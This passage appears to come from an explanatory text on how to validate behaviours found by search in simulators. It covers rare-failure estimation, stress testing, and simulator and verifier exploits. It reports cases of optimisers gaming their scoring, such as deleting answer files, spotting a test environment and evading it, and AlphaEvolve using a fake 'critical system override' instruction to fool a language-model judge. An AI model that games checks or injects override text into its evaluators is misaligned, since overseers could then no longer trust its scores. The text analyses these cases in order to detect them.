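Uesato and colleagues solved this by learning from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often. They trained a neural network on those failures to predict which starting conditions were dangerous, then tested the final agent mostly under those conditions. In the median case, they found a fall after 33 episodes instead of 110,000. To estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, they needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. This approach suits discovered behaviours because a search usually produces many weaker versions first.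 But it can fail if the final policy has a weakness that its predecessors didn't have, which is quite possible when it uses a new tactic.

Suppose the evader also always slips on a patch of ice, which it meets in 0.2% of normal rounds, so its true failure probability is 0.25%. The experimenter doesn't know about the ice and uses a test distribution in which it appears once in 100,000 rounds. In 99 out of 100 tests of 1,000 rounds, the ice never appears, and the estimate stays near 0.05%, five times too low. In the remaining test, a single slip has a weight of 200 and pushes the estimate to about 20%. The estimates are correct on average, but almost every experimenter will get a precise, wrong answer. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves that this kind of underestimate can occur without visible warning.

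A search for failures may settle on a single kind, and the remedy is to cover several. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) describes a method that learns a family of test distributions for this purpose.

Long tasks also make the estimate less reliable, because the weights from every step are multiplied together. If each of 100 steps has a weight of 1.1, the total weight is almost 14,000, and if each has a weight of 0.9, the total is about 0.00003. A few runs can then dominate the estimate. For such tasks, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) adapts the test distribution to the current state and reports more accurate estimates on four systems.

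*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the likeliest way to fail instead of estimating the total probability. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, train an agent to choose the disturbances $x_t$, such as gusts of wind or other people's movements, that solve

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in failure},$$

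where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$. At each step, the agent's reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so maximising the sum maximises the product. It also gets a bonus if the run ends in failure and a penalty if it doesn't. The penalty is smaller for near misses, which tells the agent when it is getting closer.

The most likely failure may account for only a small part of the risk. Suppose an evader loses if it slips twice in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 400, and there are 1,000 other ways to lose, each with a probability of 1 in 50,000. Together, those other ways have a probability of 2%, eight times that of the double slip. The test result also depends on the disturbance probabilities, which come from experts or data. If slips really happen one time in five instead of one in 20, the double slip is 16 times as likely as calculated.

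Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing also tends to find unavoidable failures and to repeat the same type. They found a wider range of failures by building knowledge about driving into the search. Another way to exclude unavoidable failures is to look for conditions in which one system fails and a baseline system doesn't, as Lee and colleagues did when they compared prototypes of a new aircraft collision-avoidance system with the existing one. For the pillar-circling evader, the baseline could be the late dodger. Neither kind of search can normally prove that no failures remain.

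### Who chooses the range?

Even in a simple noise test, someone has to decide how much noise to include. Suppose random steps replace a share $x$ of an evader's steps. The circling evader then lasts $60 - 100x$ seconds and the late dodger lasts $40 - 20x$. The experimenter tests every noise level from zero up to some maximum and weights them equally.

| Range of noise | Circler, average | Dodger, average | Circler, worst case | Dodger, worst case |
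|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 50 | 38 | 40 | 36 |
| 0–40% | 40 | 36 | 20 | 32 |
| 0–60% | 30 | 34 | 0 | 28 |

The circler is better on both measures with the narrowest range, and the dodger is better on both with the widest. For ranges in between, which behaviour is better depends on whether the experimenter reports the average or the worst case.

Some experimenters report the share of its normal performance that a policy keeps under noise or changed conditions, which can favour policies that attempt little. A third evader that stands in the far corner and lasts 15 seconds at any level of noise would keep 100% of its performance, while the dodger keeps only 70% at the highest level. Yet the dodger lasts at least 28 seconds in every condition. Reports should therefore give the raw scores beside any measure of stability. Caution is sometimes sensible, for example when a robot stops because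 its sensors have failed, but a score that penalises accidents should show this.

Developers who choose the range of test conditions after seeing the results can easily favour their own policy, even without meaning to. Gu and colleagues warn that researchers often test robust methods in one-off environments that may be narrow or fitted to the method. Pérez-Liébana and colleagues chose 25% noise because they wanted a large effect, which was reasonable for their purpose. They also ask whether an evolutionary search could find settings that produce any desired ranking of the programs. Shared suites such as Robust Gymnasium make it harder to tailor the test to one method, but their ranges may not match the conditions in which people will use a particular policy.

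It is better for people who know those conditions to set the range before the final test, using measurements such as weather records or sensor errors where they exist. How many rare conditions to include is partly a judgement about acceptable risk, so people whom a failure would harm should have a say. Experimenters can also publish the score at each noise level instead of a single average. In the example, the two evaders score equally at 25% noise. Whatever range the experimenter chose, a reader who expects 10% noise would choose the circler and one who expects 40% would choose the dodger.

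## How can a working tactic be told from one that only exploits the simulator?

Experimenters usually run noise tests and rule changes in the same simulator that produced the behaviour. A tactic that depends on an error in that simulator can pass all of those tests and still fail anywhere else. A *simulator exploit* is a behaviour that scores well only because the simulator or scoring program differs from what it is meant to represent. The *reality gap* is the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and in the real setting. Every simulator leaves some gap, but for an exploit the gap accounts for most of the score.

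### Why searches find errors

The simulated score of a policy $\pi$ can be written as

$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) = J_{\text{real}}(\pi) + e(\pi),$$

where $e(\pi)$ is the simulator's error for that policy. A search keeps the policy with the highest sum, so it favours large positive errors in the same way that it favours lucky scores. Rerunning the winner exposes luck, but the error comes back every time.

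Suppose the yard's simulator checks every 0.1 seconds whether the two players are within half a metre of each other, and both run at 6 metres per second. If they run straight at each other, their relative position changes by 1.2 metres between checks, but the zone that counts as a touch is only 1 metre long. An evader that charges at a random moment passes through the pursuer undetected one time in six, and one that times its charge well can do it every time. Even if only one candidate in 100,000 uses this trick, a search through a million candidates will find about ten that do, and it will select them as parents of the next generation because they score highly.

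*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' own accounts of such cases. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved swimming creatures in a simulator that used a simple method of calculating motion. The method worked well for ordinary movements but accumulated errors for fast ones, and some creatures gained free energy from these errors by twitching small body parts very quickly. In later work by Nick Cheney and colleagues, the simulator saved computing time by taking longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution produced bodies of only a few cells, the lowest of which sank into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed these cells out again, and the resulting vibration moved the creatures across the floor.

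Solving a hard problem unexpectedly fast is sometimes the first clue that a search has exploited the simulator. Robert Feldt expected evolution to need many generations to find a controller that could brake an aircraft landing on a carrier, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once. These controllers applied a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and sometimes came out as zero, which the program scored as a perfectly gentle landing.

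Fixing one error in a simulator may just lead the search to exploit another. William Punch and a group of physicists used a search to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed their model to forbid this, but the next result had a similarly low energy and broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

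A reward for novelty can make the problem worse, because a simulator error can produce outcomes that are impossible under correct physics and therefore far from everything in the archive. In the earlier example with four archived finishing positions, an evader that finished at (4, 4) had a novelty score of 3.21. If a collision error throws another evader through the wall to (30, 30), that evader scores 38.5. In a quality-diversity search, it can fill a cell that no legitimate evader can reach, so it faces no competition and raises the map's coverage.

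### How one flaw can shape both sides of a game

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment shows that an exploit can affect more than the policy that uses it. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, used self-play to train teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers then learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps in place at the edge of the play area.

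After 380 million episodes, the seekers found an answer the researchers had not expected. They pushed a box to a locked ramp, used the ramp to climb onto the box, and rode the box to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the simulator let an agent apply a force to itself even when it was not standing on the ground. If the agent was gripping the box beneath it, the box moved too.

The hiders responded to box surfing by locking every box before they built their shelter. This tactic breaks no law of physics, so an experimenter who checked only the hiders' movements would find nothing wrong, but much of the hiders' effort would be wasted if the seekers could not surf boxes. The experimenter would have to correct the physics that lets seekers surf and train both teams again to find out which of the hiders' habits are worth learning from.

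Baker and colleagues list surfing among several behaviours that exploited small inaccuracies in the simulator. Some hiders also ran out of the play area, shielding themselves with boxes.

### Loopholes in mathematical verifiers

Searches for mathematical objects don't simulate physics, but their scoring programs, or *verifiers*, can also differ from the problem they are meant to represent. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites programs, on 67 problems. They describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited faults in the set-up instead of solving the problem.

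One problem was to find how few triangles a network can contain for each possible density of connections. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 networks, each giving one point on a graph of triangles against connections. The verifier joined the points with straight lines, and AlphaEvolve had to make the area under them as small as possible. Its area was soon smaller than the proven minimum.

The error came from joining the points with straight lines. Parts of the true curve bulge upwards, so a line between two points on it can pass below the curve, where no network can lie. If the true limit followed $y = 2x - x^2$ between 0 and 1, for example, the area beneath it would be 2/3, but the area beneath a straight line between its endpoints would be only 1/2. AlphaEvolve had placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible. Georgiev and colleagues replaced the lines with a boundary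 that provably never falls below the true curve, so no set of networks could give an area below the proven minimum. The search then converged on the correct solution.

A score that beats a proven optimum is a clear sign of an exploit, but open problems have no proven optimum to compare against. Terence Tao, one of the paper's four authors, describes another case in the blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025). AlphaEvolve had to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners equidistant from it. The verifier accepted distances that agreed to a high numerical precision, so AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, which made the differences between the distances too small for the verifier to detect.

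Tao recommends using exact arithmetic or *interval arithmetic*, which calculates a range certain to contain the true value. He also recommends scoring every uncertainty against the candidate. When searching for the largest sofa that fits round a corner, the team counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. If the verifier had checked only certain moments, the sofa could have cut through the wall between those moments, much as the charging evader passes through the pursuer. Strict scoring can undervalue a correct solution whose correctness is hard to prove.

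Exact calculation doesn't help when the programmer has specified the wrong thing. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary program that was supposed to repair faulty sorting software. The test checked only whether the output was in order, and the evolved program passed by always returning an empty list. In another experiment, a candidate deleted the files containing the correct answers, after which the test gave every candidate full marks.

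Using a language model as part of the test adds another weakness. Readers' comments on Tao's post quote an AlphaEvolve solution to a logic puzzle in which a language model answered the questions. The solution got a perfect score with a question that contained a fake "critical system override" and an instruction to tell the truth whatever the puzzle's rules said. Li and colleagues classified 252 engineering solutions and found that 16 also exploited the evaluation, so such loopholes also occur outside mathematics and in newer systems.

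### Checks that need only a computer

The cheapest check is to look for violations of *invariants*, facts that must hold whatever the policy does. In the yard, a player with a top speed of 6 metres per second can't move more than 0.6 metres in 0.1 seconds, and two bodies can't occupy the same place. For a simulated machine on level ground that starts at rest, its kinetic energy at any time should not exceed the work its motors have done:

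$$E_{\text{kinetic}}(t) \le W_{\text{motors}}(t).$$

Sims's twitching swimmers and Cheney's vibrating creatures would probably have failed this test. The test needs adjusting for creatures that start tall, because falling over legitimately converts height into speed.

Checking invariants can expose behaviour that is physically impossible, but it can miss behaviour that the simulator merely models inaccurately. Sliding along a wall without friction violates no conservation law, yet a real robot may be unable to do it. The checks also cover only the laws somebody thought to include, which is why the carbon search could break a second invariant.

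Another quick test is to rerun the same behaviour with a shorter time step. If the yard's simulator checks for touches every 0.05 seconds, the charging players move only 0.6 metres relative to each other between checks, so at least one check falls inside the 1-metre touch zone and the trick stops working. A real tactic should score about the same at both time steps. The test misses errors that don't depend on the time step, such as the force that let seekers surf on boxes.

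Running the policy in a second simulator, written by other people, tests many assumptions at once. The policy should choose its actions again in the new simulator, because replaying a fixed list of actions can fail just because of tiny differences in timing. If the tactic works in only one simulator, somebody still has to find out which simulator is wrong.

A tactic that works in two simulators may still exploit an error they share. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) found that navigation agents trained in the simulator Habitat had learned to take shortcuts by sliding along walls, whereas a real robot stops when it hits a wall. Sliding makes a simulator easier for people to control, and it was also the default in MINOS and DeepMind Lab and prevalent in Gibson and AI2-THOR. The shortcut could therefore have worked in all four of those simulators and still failed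 on a real robot.

A check can also become less useful if the search receives its results. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment's unchanging inputs and stop copying there. After he varied the inputs, they evolved to copy faster only some of the time, so many of them passed the test. At least one check should therefore stay out of the search until the end.

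### Hiding unreliable details

Designers can try to stop exploits from scoring well during the search, instead of looking for them afterwards. In the 1990s, the roboticist Nick Jakobi proposed modelling only the features of the world that a behaviour should depend on, and varying everything else at random from trial to trial. A controller that relies on one of the varying details then fails in most trials, and the search discards it.

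Jakobi uses noise to keep a policy from relying on the parts of a simulator that are inaccurate, whereas noise usually tests whether a policy can cope with disturbances. Suppose the designer knows that the simulator handles collisions with the pillar badly. The designer could make the pillar throw the evader forwards in some rounds, throw it backwards in others, and hold it still in the rest. An evader that circles without touching the pillar would do equally well in every round, while one that relies on being thrown forwards would not.

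The method requires someone to know which details are unreliable. It would not have stopped the charging evader unless the designer had thought to vary the time step. It can also remove a good tactic by randomising a detail that is reliable in reality. If real people can push off from the pillar to turn faster, an evader trained under this noise will never learn to do it.

Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux addressed the same problem with the *transferability approach*, published in 2013, which uses a small number of real trials during the search. It proceeds roughly as follows:

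1. The search runs candidates in simulation and occasionally tries one on the real robot.
2. A *disparity* score records how far the robot's behaviour differed from the simulation.
3. A statistical model uses these scores to predict the disparity of candidates that have not been on the robot.
4. The search looks for candidates with both a high simulated score and a low predicted disparity.

They tested it on a small wheeled robot and a four-legged one, and about ten real trials were enough to find controllers that worked well on each. It produces a set of compromises between the two goals, and the user chooses among them.

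Ten trials can't cover every kind of behaviour, so the prediction is least reliable for candidates unlike any the robot has tried, as newly discovered behaviours often are. If the model's descriptor is the evader's finishing position, the model will make the same prediction for an evader that reaches the corner by a physically possible route and one that gets there by passing through the pursuer. The approach may also reject a tactic that works well in reality but that the simulator models badly.

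### The simulation-to-reality correlation

To judge a simulator as a whole, researchers can test several policies both in simulation and in reality and calculate how closely the two sets of scores agree. If policy $i$ scores $s_i$ in simulation and $r_i$ in reality, the *simulation-to-reality correlation* is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)(r_i - \bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2 \, \sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2}},$$

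where $\bar s$ and $\bar r$ are the averages. A value of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, and a value near 0 means that simulated scores hardly help to predict real ones. A simulator that overstates every score by 20 seconds can still have a correlation of 1, because it puts the policies in the right order.

Suppose an experimenter tests five evaders in the simulated yard and then builds robots to play in a real yard. Evader E is the one that charges through its pursuer.

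| Evader | Seconds in simulation | Seconds in reality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 |
| B | 44 | 35 |
| C | 48 | 38 |
| D | 52 | 43 |
| E | 60 | 5 |

The correlation is 0.995 for the first four evaders, so anyone who tested only those would have trusted the simulator. Adding E lowers the correlation to −0.59. The search would have chosen E, which is the worst of the five in reality.

*SimFoundry* (2026), a system for building simulated scenes, also reports the *mean maximum rank violation*, which concentrates on such mistakes. For each policy, this measure looks at every pairing with another policy that simulation and reality rank in a different order, and takes the largest difference in real scores. It then averages these largest differences over all policies. Here every wrongly ordered pair includes E, and the largest differences for the five policies are 25, 30, 33, 38 and 38 seconds,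 which average 32.8 seconds.

The two measures can disagree strongly. With 250 copies each of A, B, C and D and a single E, the correlation is now 0.95, because one bad point among 1,001 has little influence, but the mean maximum rank violation is still 31.5 seconds. A good correlation over many policies therefore gives little assurance to someone who intends to use only the highest-scoring one.

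### Agents that slid along walls

Kadian and colleagues introduced the correlation as a way of judging simulators. They scanned a lab with three arrangements of cardboard obstacles, built a replica in Habitat and sent nine trained agents along the same 15 routes in both, three times each. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours, while the simulated tests took less than a minute.

Sliding helped the agents in simulation in two ways. They kept moving after a collision, and the scoring program measured each move as a straight line from start to finish, so a slide round an obstacle could count as a path through it. The table shows what happened when the researchers switched sliding off in the test simulator. "Path efficiency" is higher when an agent reaches the goal by a shorter route.

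| | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation of path efficiency | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs in the wrong order by path efficiency, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

These correlations are imprecise because they come from only nine agents. The usual 95% intervals overlap, running from about −0.55 to 0.75 for the first success figure and from 0.41 to 0.97 for the second. Nearly all the simulated success rates were also close to 1 before the change, which left little variation to correlate. The observed shortcuts, which a real robot can't take, are stronger evidence against sliding than the correlations are.

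The 0.844 is probably also a little too high. Kadian and colleagues tested 11 levels of movement noise, each with sliding on and off, and reported the best combination. They used the same nine agents to choose it and to score it, so a fresh set of agents would give a fairer estimate. The best combination had no movement noise, although real robots never move exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their noise model didn't match the lab. If so, a feature meant to add realism made the simulator worse at predicting real performance.

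The published path-efficiency scores, averaged for each of the two groups of agents, are mixed evidence on whether the agents that trained with sliding depended on it.

| Test | Three agents trained with sliding | Six agents trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated buildings, sliding on | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Simulated buildings, sliding off | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Real lab | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Removing sliding hurt the first group more in the simulated buildings, which suggests that those policies had come to rely on it. Yet they did slightly better than the second group in the real lab. The second group also trained with movement noise, so the comparison isn't clean, but it shows that a policy can use an exploit and still have real skill. Switching off the suspected flaw and measuring how much of the score remains is more informative than labelling a policy as a cheat.

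Reported correlations between simulated and real results are higher for recent robotics simulators. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares its simulated results for picking up objects with 752 real trials and finds a correlation of 0.96. There were fewer real trials for opening and closing things, and those estimates are less certain. *X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for success rates on general manipulation tasks and 0.74 across all tasks.

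The *X2Real* figures come from a policy that never trained on simulated data, so it could not have learned the simulator's faults. They are good evidence that the simulator can test such a policy, but a search running millions of episodes in it might still find something to exploit. A correlation between real and simulated scores also can't show whether the policy behaved the same way in both. When putting a spoon into a bowl, the policy succeeded in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones, "but in different ways".

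### Behaviours discovered in simulation and tried on robots

The most direct test is to run the discovered behaviour in reality. Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning*, did this with groups of eight small wheeled robots. Each robot had one sensor that detected whether another robot was ahead. Its policy consisted of four numbers: a speed and a turning rate for when it detected another robot, and another pair for when it didn't.

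Before searching, the researchers measured how the real robots behaved and corrected both the simulator and the robots. For example, they added friction to simulated collisions and bumpers to the real robots. They also limited the simulated speed to 9 centimetres per second because the sensor missed other robots at higher speeds. Where they couldn't model something accurately, they tried to make it harder in simulation than in reality so that the search could not rely on it, an approach similar to Jakobi's.

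They then ran novelty search six times, three with a descriptor learned from videos and three with one written by hand. Each run tried 5,000 policies and grouped them to select ten representatives. Half of the resulting 60 showed no collective behaviour, and the researchers ran the other 30 on the robots. For comparison, they repeated the three searches with the learned descriptor in the original simulator, without most of the corrections.

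| Simulator | Policies tried on robots | Worked first time | Worked within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 30 | 20 (67%) | 27 (90%) |
| Original | 18 | 4 (22%) | 5 (28%) |

The paper gives the first success rate as 70%, but 20 out of 30 is 67%. The difference between the simulators is large with either figure. Success within three attempts is a lenient standard, since a policy that works half the time has an 87.5% chance of passing. The researchers also judged success by the overall pattern and did not require each robot to follow its simulated path.

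In the corrected simulator, the searches found three behaviours: gathering together, spreading out and driving round in a circle. In the original simulator, they found two more. The robots either slid along the walls or milled around a common centre, slipping past each other when they collided. Friction prevented both behaviours from working in reality. Counting behaviours in simulation alone would have made the worse simulator appear to lead to more discoveries.

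Mattson and colleagues conclude that the real robots can't perform these two behaviours. But the trials tested particular policies, and a different one might still make the robots mill without colliding. About half of the policies from the original simulator that failed were for gathering or circling, which the robots can do. A failed trial may therefore mean only that the policy needs adjusting. The three behaviours that did transfer were robust enough to use but not new to people, as other researchers had already designed swarms to do each of them.

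A behaviour evolved without a simulator can still depend on quirks of the hardware and its surroundings. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a physical reconfigurable chip to distinguish two electrical signals, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. But Lehman and colleagues report that the circuit worked only at the temperatures in the lab and relied on manufacturing quirks of that one chip. Its performance fell when Thompson disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit. A real trial shows only that a behaviour works on the equipment and in the conditions tested, so trials on a second chip and in a warmer room would have been a stronger test.

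### When people disagree about what counts as an exploit

A strange behaviour can be a working tactic rather than an exploit. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved real two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light, and some of them approached it by spinning. Spinning looked less efficient than the standard design, which steers gently left and right, but it kept working at high speeds and was less likely to get the robot stuck in corners.

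Babak Hodjat suspected a bug when an evolutionary search solved a logic problem with seemingly too few rules. The solution passed a test of every possible case, but it relied on the order in which the software evaluated its rules. It was therefore correct in that software but might fail in a program that used a different order. Whether it counts as an exploit depends on where it will be run.

Two tricks that Chrabaszcz and colleagues found in the Atari game Q*bert raise the same question. In their description of the first, the agent loses a life by luring an enemy off the edge but earns enough points to win it back. Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, instead attribute the trick to a known bug that stops the game from counting the lost life. The trick is an unattractive but legal tactic if the first explanation is right, but depends on a programming error if the second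 is. Watching the life counter in a replay should show which is correct.

The second trick, with the blinking platforms, undoubtedly depends on a bug. The previous record was about 24,000 points, and the on-screen counter, which only goes up to 99,999, rolled over many times. The winning policy averaged 263,242 points, but none of its games scored near that, because a few scores were enormous and many were low. Only one of the three training runs found the trick.

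But the bug appears to be in the Atari game itself, so it isn't a difference between a simulator and what it simulates, unless the Atari game is standing in for something else. Silicon UK's *‘Evolutionary’ AI Tricks Classic Video Game Q*bert Into Delivering Points Overdrive* reports that Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade version, said the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right" and doubted that the arcade machine would do the same.

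| What the score is supposed to measure | Is the blinking-platform trick an exploit? |
|---|---|
| The highest possible score in the Atari game | No |
| Skill at the arcade game | Yes, if Davis is right |
| How well a search method learns games in general | Yes, because the score mostly reflects whether it found one bug |

A similar dispute, with higher stakes, concerns air combat. In August 2020, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between AI agents flying simulated F-16 fighters armed only with guns. The winning agent, built by Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five rounds to none. It relied heavily on head-on attacks, firing accurately during the brief moments the two aircraft flew towards each other.

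Critics objected that the simulator told the agent exactly where its opponent was, which no real sensor does, and that US training rules forbid head-on gun attacks because the aircraft may collide. The exact position matters because, at a range of 600 metres, a sideways error of 10 metres in the opponent's estimated position would put the aim off by about one degree, which could easily turn a hit into a miss.

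The second objection is weaker as a criticism of the simulator. The rule protects pilots during training, so a simulator without it may represent combat more faithfully. But the objection does affect what the 5–0 result means, because the human had trained for years under a rule the agent had never learned, and the agent risked nothing in a collision.

Later flights tested whether AI agents could manoeuvre a real aircraft close to another one while obeying safety rules. In September 2023, DARPA and the US Air Force had newer AI agents fly the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Because the safety rules applied, the flights could not establish whether the head-on gun attacks of 2020 would work, and the organisers did not announce who had won.

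Testing those attacks with real aircraft would risk a collision, but researchers could rerun the simulated rounds with delays and errors added to the opponent's reported position, based on measurements from real sensors. If the agent kept winning in the same way, perfect information would no longer explain its success.
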